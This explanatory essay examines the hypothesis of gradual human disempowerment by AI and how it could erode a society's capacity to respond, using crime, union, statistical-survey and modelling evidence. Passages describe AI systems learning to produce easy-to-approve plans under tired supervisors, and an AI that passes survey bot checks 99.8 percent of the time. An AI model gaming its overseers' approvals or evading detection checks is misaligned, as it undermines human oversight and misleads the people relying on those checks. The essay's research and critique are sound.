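# How gradual loss of human influence can weaken society's capacity to correct it

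## What it means for a society to lose its capacity to respond

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that, over the long run, people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture in small steps as firms, governments and individuals hand more work and decisions to AI systems. This could happen without any machine rebelling or any group seizing power. Disempowerment here means losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes in the systems people depend on. People's ability to notice and stop this process depends on official statistics, newspapers, expert knowledge, trust between citizens, unions and courts, but the process may weaken these too.

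The pattern is older than AI, and organized crime is a clear example. Durán is a working-class city of about 300,000 people in Ecuador, across the river from Guayaquil. On May 15, 2023, gunmen attacked the convoy taking Luis Chonillo to his swearing-in as mayor. He survived by hiding in the bathroom of a nearby house, but two police bodyguards and a bystander died, as Phillips and Moncada (2024) reported in *‘Every day someone dies’*. Earlier that day, according to Deibert's *City Under Siege*, Chonillo said he had found people at city hall destroying municipal documents and discs. That October, Kahn (2023) reported for the American radio network NPR that more than 220 people had been killed in Durán that year. She spoke to a teacher who withheld her full name for fear of the gangs, and to a parent whose family had received a threatening letter with two bullets. The parent said the police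 did nothing and could not even protect the mayor.

Each gain for the gangs makes the next one easier. A witness who has watched the police fail to protect a mayor will probably not testify. Without testimony, prosecutors lose cases, and gang members who stay free can go on threatening witnesses and bribing officers. The Ecuadorian news site Primicias, in *Gobierno se mueve a Durán*, describes gangs with enough economic and political power in parts of the city to amount to a parallel state, and reports 145 homicides per 100,000 residents for 2023. Chonillo himself later came under investigation. The Rio Times reports that evidence at a trial showed a gang figure had demanded money, contracts and city jobs in return for supporting his campaign. Chonillo denies any links to crime. The case complicates the account of a mayor fighting the gangs, and it shows that corruption also makes it harder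 for residents to tell which officials are on their side.

Nearly two years into the government's declared war on criminal groups, International Crisis Group (2025) found that joint military and police operations had brought only brief success, and that corruption in the ports, the prisons and the state itself was helping to cause the violence.

One country's crime wave doesn't prove that a loop is at work, since gangs also settle where the state was already weak. Sicily offers better evidence. *Weak States* (Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca, 2017) estimated how the Mafia affected the places it took over, and found large negative effects on literacy and public goods in the 1910s and 1920s. By the 1960s to 1980s, most of the effects were weaker and often only marginally significant, which counts against the idea that such declines always continue to the end. But the Mafia's effect on political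 competition remained strong, damaging a means by which voters might have replaced the people governing them.

### The hypothesis about AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar worry to whole societies. Their argument rests on six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
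2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the systems need human labor and thought in order to run.
3. As AI replaces that labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may make the pursuit of those rewards more effective.
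5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can aggravate failures in the rest.
6. If several of them drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. A permanent loss of this kind would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or ruins its prospects for good.

In an interview with CBS News for *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit said that states need citizens to pay taxes and fight in the army, so rulers have reason to keep them content. He compared a state whose economy and army run on AI to today's oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they can do without most citizens' taxes.

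Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans would not necessarily notice their loss of influence and coordinate to stop it. Their argument relies on the fifth claim. If voters try to use the state to protect human jobs, companies that profit from replacing workers have reason to spend some of that wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and any success makes them richer still. Protecting one system also shifts the burden to another. If citizens live on state payments because wages have gone, they depend entirely on the state staying responsive to them, just when it needs them less.

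Pressure passing between the economy and the state explains why resistance might fail, but it doesn't by itself explain why people would fail to notice the problem. The paper's closing remarks add that the process may undermine the usual ways of correcting course and may cause harms that people cannot easily recognize in advance. Kulveit and colleagues also published the argument as a peer-reviewed position paper at a leading machine-learning conference. Position papers argue a case without testing it, and critics dispute several of the premises.

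Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a related slow failure in which AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure, human reasoning gradually loses influence over events, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes a similar "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller AI-related disruptions build up and weaken society's systems until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

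### Three kinds of feedback

The word "feedback" covers several things here, and the argument depends on keeping them apart.

Reinforcing feedback amplifies a change, while balancing feedback is a response that reduces it. The Donella Meadows Project illustrates the difference with animals. Chickens lay eggs that become more chickens, while predators and fishermen limit the growth of a school of fish. Meadows, a systems scientist, ranked places to intervene in a system and included the strength of balancing loops "relative to the impacts they are trying to correct against". A response that was strong enough last year may therefore be too weak this year, either because the problem has grown or because the response has shrunk.

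Second-order feedback is a loop in which a problem damages the capacity to reduce it. Suppose, for example, that a problem grows by 5 percent a year and a response removes 8 percent a year, so the problem shrinks. Now suppose the problem also weakens the response by one percentage point each year, so that the response removes 8 percent, then 7, then 6. The problem still shrinks for three years, and anyone tracking only its size would miss the weakening response. It then holds level in the fourth year and grows every year after that, even though its underlying growth rate is still 5 percent.

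A more realistic case is a factory that installs robots, causing some of its workers to lose their jobs or take worse ones. Their lower income is a first-order loss. It may be severe, but their union can still bargain over severance pay, retraining or the pace of the change. If the robots also shrink the union's membership so much that the local branch closes, the workers suffer a second-order loss, because they no longer have a branch to bargain for them when the next machines arrive.

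There is some evidence that this happens. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) estimates union density, the share of workers who belong to a union, by region and industry in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018, and compares regions by their exposure to industrial robots. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out values are) lowered union density by about 34 percent of a standard deviation. Density fell because employment moved out of manufacturing and into work such as retail, hospitality and personal care. Workers in heavily automated industries did not clearly leave their unions. *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, a plain-language account of the study published by IZA World of Labor, explains that small firms and high turnover make organizing hard in the growing sectors. A union can therefore lose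 its base even when its remaining members are as committed as before.

Balcázar (2022), in *Unions and robots*, also finds a decline in the United States, using data from 2004 to 2014, but explains it differently. He argues that robots make skilled workers more productive, so they give up more by spending time on union activity. The link is not settled, since other work on Europe and the United States over the same years, using different measures of exposure to automation, finds no significant effect on union membership. This research makes the second-order loss plausible, but all of it concerns industrial robots before the spread of generative AI, so it cannot be used to estimate the size of any such effect from AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage as employers need workers less, which would weaken even a union that kept all its members.

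### What a response is made of

Response capacity is a society's ability to notice a problem, understand it, agree on a response and carry it out. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) defines a disempowerment spiral as a feedback loop in which an ongoing threat reduces the capacity of a person, company or whole society to respond to it. Its examples include HIV, which destroys the immune system that would fight it, and cults, which cut members off from the friends who might help them leave. The essay also gives the most useful breakdown of response capacity, which has three parts.

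Reasoning capacity is the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do. Official statistics help a government notice problems, for example by showing which occupations are losing jobs to AI. Journalists find out what firms and officials would rather leave out of the figures. Experts judge whether an explanation is right and whether a remedy would work, but they need practice to keep that skill. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop doing a task lose the ability to do it, so there may be no human who can fix things when something goes wrong. Reasoning capacity also requires attention, because even a well-documented problem will go unanswered if no legislator or voter has time for it.

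Coordination capacity is a group's ability to act together against the threat. It depends on trust, because people who expect others to cheat or lie have little reason to make the first sacrifice. It also depends on organizations, because a thousand workers with the same complaint can do very little without one to call meetings, collect dues and speak for them.

Implementation capacity is the ability to act on a decision. In a society, this depends mostly on law and the people who enforce it. A court order or a tax binds even those who disagree with it, provided that officials carry it out. Organizations also contribute. For example, a union that wins an agreement also checks whether the employer keeps it.

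The three parts overlap. A union informs its members, brings them together and bargains for them, so closing one can hurt all three at once. In Durán, the destruction of the city's records damaged reasoning, threats to families made coordination dangerous, and bribed or frightened police meant that even a good decision might not be carried out. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt observe that in most of their cases the damage is similarly broad and leaves the actor exposed to other threats. HIV, for example, usually kills through infections that a healthy body would have survived. They also expect the actor to become unable to recover without outside help well before it has lost everything.

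These distinctions are useful, but the essay is a set of notes built on illustrations and, by its own account, has no tight argument for applying the idea to most existential risks. It collects cases that fit and does not count the threats that provoked a strong early response and then disappeared, so it does not show how common the spirals are.

### What response capacity is not

Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Kasirzadeh uses the word this way when she writes of weakened systems that a modest disturbance could bring down. A society can be highly resilient and still have little capacity to respond. For example, a rich country could pay generous benefits to displaced workers for decades without anyone working out who now makes the decisions those workers used to influence. The benefits might even delay a response, because nothing would seem urgent.

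State capacity is narrower than response capacity. *Social conflict, Mafia, and state capacity* (Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca, 2017) describes it as the state's ability to provide public services, resolve conflicts and regulate economic activity. Response capacity includes these abilities when officials use them against the problem, as well as newspapers, universities, unions and neighbors who talk to each other. The two can move in opposite directions. A government that gives its police better surveillance equipment gains state capacity, but if it uses the equipment to frighten reporters, the society becomes less able to find out what is going wrong.

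Willingness to act is also different from the capacity to respond. People can want change without being able to bring it about, like the frightened parents of Durán, who want fewer murders. Conversely, well-informed citizens might debate and decide to leave certain choices to machines. They would give up some influence, but they would keep their capacity to respond if they could still reverse the decision.

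In practice, incapacity and consent are hard to tell apart. People who have learned that the police do nothing stop calling them, and a survey might well record that as indifference. Public inaction on AI is therefore weak evidence of either. It would be more informative to look at people who try to change something and how far they get.

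## The argument for a self-reinforcing loss, premise by premise

The claim that a loss of influence can feed on itself rests on four premises:

1. Societies correct harmful trends only through identifiable capacities, such as the abilities to reason about a problem, coordinate a response and carry it out.
2. Disempowerment weakens those capacities.
3. Weaker capacities let disempowerment go further.
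4. The damage outruns repair and resistance.

The first three premises describe a loop but don't establish how strong it is. Many such loops stay small. Someone who sleeps badly may worry about it and sleep worse the next night, yet most people recover within a week or two. Only the fourth premise implies that the loss keeps growing, and it is harder to support than the others because it is a claim about relative speeds.

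### Substitutes and outside help

The best objection to the first premise is that a society which loses one means of correction may find another. If a city's newspaper closes, a national paper or a university researcher may still expose a crooked contract. Help can also come from abroad. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the United States, the European Union and China have such different institutions that AI will spread through them at different speeds and along different paths. If so, some countries may keep capacities that others have lost, and those others could copy or borrow them.

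Kulveit and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that a substitute may only shift the burden, as when state payments replace wages. Similarly, a government that regulates AI-generated media to protect its citizens from manipulation can gain power over what they read and watch, which makes it harder for them to hold the government to account. Giving voters more power over the state instead leaves the state more exposed to whatever AI has done to the culture. The second reply is that the same incentives apply everywhere. A country that insists on human judgment in its army and economy may fall behind rivals that don't, so the potential helpers are under pressure too.

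Substitutes may also share a weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information. Ten newsrooms that all search documents with one company's AI system would miss the same documents.

These replies work well against substitutes inside the affected system but less well against those outside it. The premise also becomes true by definition, and useless for prediction, if its defenders call anything that ever corrects a trend a "capacity". To avoid this, they have to name the capacities in advance and count any society's recovery without them as a failure of the premise.

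### Whether AI weakens the response or strengthens it

The second premise has some support from the finding that industrial robots lowered union density in western Europe. Kulveit and colleagues add a mechanism that could operate before any machine takes over the work. If firms and workers expect AI to do a job soon, neither has much reason to pay for years of training. The resulting decline in human skill makes the switch to AI more necessary.

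Two recent papers describe how human supervision of AI might weaken. In *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), people check a system's work less carefully because it is usually right, as they tend to do with reliable automation. Managers see the work flowing smoothly and raise the quotas, which leaves even less time for checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how weak supervision could also change the AI system. A tired supervisor approves plans quickly if they read well. If developers then treat those approvals as evidence of success and use them in training, the system may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to approve. That would make careful supervision harder still. Researchers have documented the initial drop in monitoring, but the complete loops remain proposals.

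The best objection to the second premise is that AI could also strengthen the response. A reporter with a good AI system could search a million leaked documents in an afternoon. A labor ministry could forecast which towns are about to lose jobs, and workers who speak different languages could organize together. If these gains exceed the losses, the premise fails even if every mechanism above is real.

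The usual reply, that the same tools also help the other side, shows that the gains are insecure but not how large they are. A government that can forecast job losses may also be able to forecast protests. Ownership matters too, since a newsroom that rents its search tool from a company it is investigating could lose access when it most needs it. The premise has to be checked separately for each capacity, and it could easily hold for expert skill and fail for forecasting.

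### Whether a weaker response makes the problem worse

Losing capacity may do no harm if there was some to spare. A country with ten good newspapers, for example, might lose two and still learn about every major scandal. Capacity also matters less when something else is holding back the response. A legislature that understands a problem but doesn't care won't do better with more analysts. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that feedback isn't necessarily destabilizing. A response can dampen a disturbance, and even a reinforcing effect can stay within bounds, so anyone who predicts a runaway process has to establish the direction and strength of the feedback in that system.

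Spare capacity delays the effects of a loss, but it can also hide the loss. As long as the remaining eight newspapers catch every scandal, nobody has a reason to worry about the two that closed. The same may be true of a whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage in which output grows quickly and people become richer, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Ordinary measures such as GDP would look excellent. By the time the loss affected anything people normally track, most of the spare capacity might be gone.

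The third premise is therefore plausible once the margin is gone and capacity limits the response. Before then it may be false, and few people would be able to tell which case applied.

### Backlash

The fourth premise fails if people fight back hard enough. Jedlička objects that in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh, all the feedback makes matters worse and society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. He thinks this is unlikely, because rapid technological change has repeatedly led to organized resistance.

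His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm laborers attacked threshing machines. A more recent case is the Writers Guild of America, which won contract rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects AI to displace many skilled professionals, who may organize more easily than earlier victims of automation. He cites the psychological theory of reactance, according to which people who feel a valued freedom is under threat become motivated to restore it. If that holds for AI, disempowerment could produce the resistance that limits it. He even expects that anticipation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to change its course before it arrives.

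Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest mostly to explain why it might stop working. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and police who can refuse an order, and an automated force would remove that limit on their power. It might also predict unrest and shut it down early. But this argument applies only after a state has automated its security forces. It doesn't explain why people would fail to resist in the years before that, when they would still have unions, elections and police officers who live in their neighborhoods.

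The historical evidence that people resist is stronger than the evidence that their resistance works. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often corrected themselves in the past, but that doesn't guarantee they will when facing AI systems that are smarter than people. He accepts that a state might suppress an uprising and come out stronger, and that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

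Backlash depends on response capacity as well. Jedlička notes that the political effect of layoffs depends on whom the public blames for them, whether or not AI was the cause. A poorly informed public could blame the wrong company or country, and anger without organizations behind it may produce a week of protests but no law. So the fact that people resist neither establishes nor refutes the fourth premise, which depends on how quickly resistance and repair work compared with how quickly the damage occurs.

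### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows why the speeds matter. Every number in it is invented, and it estimates nothing about the real world.

Let *P* be the size of a problem and *C* a society's capacity to respond, where 0 is none and 1 is full capacity. Each year they change as follows:

$$\text{change in } P = P\,(0.10 - 0.20\,C)$$

$$\text{change in } C = r\,(1 - C) - d\,P\,C$$

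Without any response, the problem grows by 10 percent a year. At full capacity, the response lowers that growth rate by 20 percentage points, so the problem shrinks by 10 percent a year. At a capacity of 0.5, the problem stays the same size. In the second equation, the repair rate *r* is the share of missing capacity that people rebuild each year, and *d* sets how much capacity each unit of the problem destroys. If *d* is zero, there is no second-order feedback.

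All four runs below start with a capacity of 0.9 and go forward one year at a time.

| Starting problem | Repair rate *r* | Damage rate *d* | Lowest capacity in 20 years | Problem after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.37 and shrinking |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 and still falling | 3.8 and growing |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.48 and shrinking |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.4 and shrinking |

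The feedback loop is present throughout the first run, but it does not cause a runaway loss. The problem damages capacity for 16 years while shrinking faster than capacity does, and then capacity starts to recover.

The second run uses the same rules but starts with a larger problem. For six years the problem shrinks, from 3 to about 2.44, while capacity falls from 0.9 to below 0.5. The problem then grows every year without limit, which a real loss of influence couldn't do, since people can't lose more influence than they have. When capacity starts at 0.9, the dividing line between the two runs' outcomes is a starting problem of just under 1.7.

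The last two runs start with the same large problem, and the society recovers in both. In one, the problem doesn't damage capacity. In the other, the damage is as severe as before, but people rebuild it four times as fast. A loop like this runs away only under some conditions, and showing that a problem damages capacity doesn't show that those conditions hold.

The model can also accommodate the objections to the premises. If outside help keeps capacity from falling below 0.6, the problem shrinks every year, however large it is at the start. If AI tools make each unit of capacity twice as effective, so that 0.20 becomes 0.40, the second run also ends in recovery. Backlash would require an extra term that makes capacity grow as the problem grows. Jedlička objects to the omission of this effect.

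### Sahoo's forecast of 15 to 20 years

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) presents a model, with dates, of governments that already use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people do. In the model, AI systems push the most emotional issues to the top of the agenda. Officials rush from one crisis to the next and hand more decisions to AI to save time. The people who worked on long-term prevention leave or move to emergency work, and eventually nobody can challenge the AI's recommendations.

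His equation for human decision-making capacity is:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

*D* is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. *U* is 1 in years when people don't use their capacity and 0 when they do. Sahoo writes this term slightly differently. He sets δ, the loss from delegation, at 0.08 a year and α, the loss from disuse, at 0.09. He reports that with these values, capacity falls to a threshold of irreversibility after 15 to 20 years. With slower rates this takes 40 to 50 years, and with faster ones it takes 8 to 12.

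The equation has no recovery term. Each year it multiplies capacity by a number no greater than 1, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. With full delegation and no use, capacity falls 17 percent a year, leaving about 6 percent after 15 years. Sahoo presents the threshold as robust because it appears at every combination of rates he tried, but those rates changed only the speed of a decline that was already built into the equation.

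This also conflicts with other parts of the paper. Sahoo says that a society with high initial capacity can keep delegation in check, yet under his equation even a little delegation lowers capacity every year, whatever its starting level. He reports that a full redesign of institutions lets capacity recover, which the equation as printed can't produce.

The sources for the two rates are also a problem. Sahoo cites a 2009 article by Lewandowsky and others, "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", for the claim that complex cognitive skills decline by 10 to 20 percent a month without practice. For losses of capability when staff change roles, he cites an article whose title begins "Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity". Judging by the titles alone, neither article seems to measure how institutions lose skill.

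Sahoo's arithmetic is also inconsistent. He first converts monthly losses of up to 20 percent into an annual rate of 8 to 12 percent. A few lines later, he says that monthly losses of 10 to 20 percent amount to 60 to 95 percent a year. The second conversion is roughly right, so the first is far too low.

He also tests the idea against US federal budgets. By his figures, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis, while its share of all federal spending fell from about 86 to 52 percent. Those shares imply a total federal budget of roughly $175 billion, but the US government spends trillions a year. Even if the figures were correct, a smaller prevention budget would be only indirect evidence that officials had become less able to challenge a decision.

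Sahoo acknowledges that his parameters are very uncertain and that one country's budget is a narrow test. His account of crises crowding out prevention may still be right, but the 15-to-20-year figure shouldn't be used as a forecast or as evidence that the decline can't be reversed.

### A model in which people can relearn

*The enrichment paradox*, by Park, Kim and Han (2026), three engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, models how people's skill changes as they delegate tasks to AI, which is a narrower question. It assumes that people learn by practicing, learn faster when they already have some skill, and forget what they delegate. In the model, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are. Unlike Sahoo's model, this one includes a small term for relearning from almost nothing, for example through formal education.

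As long as the AI falls short of full human capability, their equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep their full skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and keep almost no skill. In simulations, skill drops steeply once AI reaches about 85 percent of expert ability. Recovery from such low skill is possible but very slow, because people have so little left to build on.

Some conditions in the simulations also reduce the loss of skill. With AI at 90 percent of expert ability, average skill settles at about 0.16 of its maximum. Making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises that to about 0.31. In a similar set of runs, an AI that is unavailable a quarter of the time leaves people with 2.7 times as much skill as one that is always available. Both measures still leave people with only about a third of full skill. Average skill is also higher when individuals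 differ in how much they use AI, because those who delegate little keep their ability.

Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports the rates at which people forget, but doesn't establish the two stable outcomes or the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. Their model also covers only individual skill. A society could lose much of its skill and still have the courts and unions to demand a training program, or it could keep its experts but have nobody willing to listen to them.

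Together, the models support the first three premises as a coherent possibility but leave the fourth open. The outcome depends on the repair rate, which nobody has measured for a whole society's response capacity.

### Where the loop starts

The starting conditions are also disputed. Kulveit and colleagues begin with institutions that serve people fairly well, and Sahoo treats the loss of human judgment as a result of delegating to AI. An opposing view is that society's capacity to respond was already poor. On this view, schools favored whatever was easy to measure, news outlets chased attention, and legislatures responded mostly to the wealthy, all before AI could have been responsible. AI would then speed up an old decline, and the weak institutions would help explain why people delegate so much to it.

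Society's starting capacity could matter a great deal. In the invented model, a problem of size 1 fades away if capacity starts at 0.9 but grows forever if capacity starts at 0.4, even with the same repair and damage rates. Someone who wrongly assumed a healthy start would predict recovery and propose remedies that courts, voters and regulators can't deliver.

But a poor starting point doesn't prove that a runaway loss is under way. If capacity has been low for decades without collapsing, people must be repairing it about as fast as they lose it, or the damage must be slower than the argument assumes. Either would count against the fourth premise. Capacity may also never have been much higher, and people may remember the past too kindly.

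Kulveit and colleagues can accept much of this criticism. They say they don't claim that today's institutions satisfy people completely, and their argument requires only that people still have some influence to lose. The dispute matters more for anyone who wants to date the decline or attribute it to AI. If an institution was already weakening before AI could have affected it, its later decline isn't evidence of an AI-driven loop unless the decline sped up or people became slower to correct it.

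## Noticing change: official statistics and surveys

Governments measure unemployment mainly by surveying a sample of households and scaling up the answers, because no register lists everyone who is looking for a job. If AI begins to displace large numbers of workers, these surveys should be among the first sources to show it. Fewer people answer them than a decade ago. That decline began well before generative AI, but it shows how a society can become worse at noticing a problem and how long it takes to restore that ability.

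### From a sample to a national figure

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). According to BLS's *CPS Response Rates*, the sample contains about 60,000 households, and interviewers try to reach each one eight times over 16 months. They ask whether each household member aged 15 or older worked or looked for work during a particular week. A person who has no job and isn't looking for one is outside the labor force and doesn't count as unemployed.

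Each household in the sample is weighted to represent roughly two thousand others. Statisticians adjust the weights so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics, such as age and sex. If only half the expected number of young men answer, each one who does counts about double. This works if the young men who answered resemble those who didn't, but the weights can't correct for a difference that nobody has measured.

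Price surveys use the same principle. Collectors record the prices of the same goods each month in a sample of shops and cities, and statisticians weight each price change by how much households spend on that kind of good. If rent makes up a third of spending and rises by 6 percent, it adds 2 percentage points to inflation. In 2025, BLS stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Nebraska; Provo, Utah; and Buffalo, New York, citing a lack of resources. Elsewhere, it filled in more of the missing prices using prices from other areas or for less similar goods. BLS still published the national index, so most people who used it would have noticed no difference.

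### When the people who don't answer are different

In a hypothetical labor force of 1,000 people, 600 answer a survey, and 24 of them, or 4 percent, are unemployed. Among the 400 who don't answer, 32, or 8 percent, are unemployed. The survey therefore shows an unemployment rate of 4 percent, but the true rate is 5.6 percent, or 56 people.

The missing 1.6 points are nonresponse bias, an error that arises because the people who answer differ from the people who don't. It equals the share who don't answer multiplied by the difference between the two groups:

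$$0.40 \times (4 - 8) = -1.6$$

Asking ten times as many people wouldn't help if the same kinds of people stayed silent. The survey would still show 4 percent, but the figure would look more precise.

The size of the bias can't be judged from the response rate alone. Suppose 90 percent of people answer and their unemployment rate is 4 percent, while the rate among the other 10 percent is 20 percent. The true rate is again 5.6 percent and the survey again shows 4. If only 30 percent answer but the rest have the same unemployment rate, there is no bias. BLS cautions that response rates "don't relate well to nonresponse bias".

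A steady bias also does little harm to anyone watching for change, because the figure still rises and falls at the right times. A bias that grows along with the problem is dangerous because it can hide the change. If unemployment among the 400 people who don't respond rises from 8 to 13 percent while everyone else stays at 4, the true rate climbs from 5.6 to 7.6 percent, but the survey shows 4 percent both times.

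### The United States: a long decline with little measured damage

Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Survey* (2026) puts the response rate of the Current Population Survey at 90 percent in 2013 and 82 percent in February 2020. The rate fell to 70.2 percent early in the pandemic and recovered to 79 percent by September 2020. After that it dropped by more than 2 percentage points a year, according to the Atlanta Fed's *More than missing data* (2026).

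The United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a federal government shutdown prevented that month's survey. The response rate in November was 64 percent, the lowest in recent history according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys*. The shutdown may have contributed by interrupting the letters that the Census Bureau normally sends to households before their first interview.

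According to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), studies by agency staff found that this had only limited effects on the accuracy of the household survey. That is reassuring, but the agencies were checking their own work, and BLS hasn't released its assessments of the separate survey of employers.

BLS expects that a further decline would slowly make the survey less able to detect real changes, especially in estimates from small samples. If AI first displaced a narrow group of workers, such as junior paralegals, the evidence would be in those small-sample estimates.

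### The United Kingdom: a breakdown and a partial repair

The response rate for Britain's Labour Force Survey fell much further. Thomas (2026), in *The UK's flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable*, puts it at 47.6 percent in the summer of 2013. City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation* reports that it fell from 39 percent in 2019 to 13 percent by 2023. In October 2023 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended the publications that relied on the survey, and didn't resume them until February 2024. The publications also lost their status as accredited official statistics, a mark of quality.

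The ONS then offered people larger incentives to take part, added interviewers and enlarged the sample. By January to March 2026, the data covered 80,078 people, up from about 44,000 at the low point and close to the 84,000 of late 2019. These totals include some people whose answers the ONS carried forward from an earlier interview.

The response rate has recovered much less. It was 25.5 percent for the same months, excluding carried-forward answers, according to the ONS. The office got more answers partly by approaching more households, which reduces random error but not bias. Employment rate estimates are now as precise as before the pandemic, but unemployment rate estimates are still less precise.

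Some evidence on the bias comes from people first interviewed in early 2025. Those who had dropped out a year later were younger than those who answered all five interviews, and a larger share of them were unemployed. The published shares imply unemployment rates, before any weighting, of about 4.0 percent for the dropouts and 3.6 percent for those who answered all five, a much smaller gap than the one between 8 and 4 percent in the invented example. But the dropouts had agreed to at least one interview. Two-thirds of the eligible households in Great Britain didn't give even one, and the survey can't show how many people in them are out of work.

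The repair has been slow because each household stays in the survey for about a year, so some improvements take at least 15 months to reach the estimates in full. The ONS has also had to run the old survey alongside its replacement, which will collect most answers online. In May 2026 an error left the old survey short of telephone interviewers for more than a month. The ONS found a minimal effect on the headline rates and a small but noticeable one on hours worked, and admitted that it should have caught the error sooner. It has postponed the switch to the new survey from November 2026 to 2027, as Beyond the Vote's *Letter from James Benford, Director General for Surveys and Economic Statistics Group* (2026) reports.

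### Revisions and the dismissal of the BLS commissioner

On August 1, 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after a weak jobs report that also sharply lowered the figures for the two previous months. He said, without evidence, that someone had rigged the numbers.

Large revisions have an ordinary explanation. The employer survey asks firms how many people they have on their payrolls, and many reply late. In 2024 the responses covered about 60 percent of the sample on average at first publication and about 90 percent two months later. BLS then checks the results against unemployment-insurance records, which cover nearly all jobs. GAO follows the figure for July 2023 through this process:

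| Published | Jobs added in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | 187,000 |
| September 2023 | 157,000 |
| October 2023 | 236,000 |
| February 2024 | 184,000 |
| February 2025 | 148,000 |

Such a figure has a margin of error of about 130,000 before it is compared with insurance records. Someone who saw only the numbers change might well suspect manipulation. GAO found that BLS met its goals for precision and revision size in fiscal years 2020 through 2025, though BLS relaxed one goal during the pandemic.

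Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau from the conservative Heritage Foundation, to replace McEntarfer, and withdrew the nomination that fall. The dismissal could do harm even if nobody alters a figure, because the public now has a reason to doubt any good jobs report published under a president who fired an official over a bad one. The public also has fewer outside experts to turn to, because the Departments of Commerce and Labor eliminated three advisory committees in 2025, which GAO says left gaps in regular feedback from users and technical specialists. The American Statistical Association's reports, *The Nation's Data at Risk*, warn about this combination of falling response, tight budgets and weak protection from political interference.

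### AI systems that pose as respondents

Opinion polls and much academic research rely on cheaper online surveys, often of people who sign up for small payments. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI system could pass as a person in such surveys. His system gives each fictional respondent an age, income, education and home state, and stores its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. He ran it 300 times on each of 20 questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8 percent.

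Westwood then analyzed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. He calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. The number is small because the race was close. In a poll of that size, a lead of one percentage point is about 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it. Moving the new result outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 false answers.

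This was a demonstration and a calculation, and nobody corrupted those polls. An attacker would need accounts on the survey platform and would have to get them selected for the sample. Westwood thinks that surveys which choose people by address or random telephone number are probably immune. The official labor surveys in both countries choose people in these ways. As they move online, they may face some risk because an invited household could let an AI system fill in the form, but an outsider still couldn't enroll a thousand invented households.

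In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for tests that real people pass and AI systems fail, to estimate how often AI systems already answer online surveys. Of 211 people tested in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five best tests. The tests caught every custom-built AI system whose designer didn't know them in advance. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6 to 41 percent, though some of them may be people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

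One designer who did know the tests built a system they never detected. Zhang and colleagues think this is a minor threat, because each completed survey cost $6.23 to run and paid only $1. That loss would deter someone who wants to earn money, but not someone who wants to shift a poll's results. Submitting 52 false answers would cost that person about $324, though they would also have to learn the tests and get into the sample.

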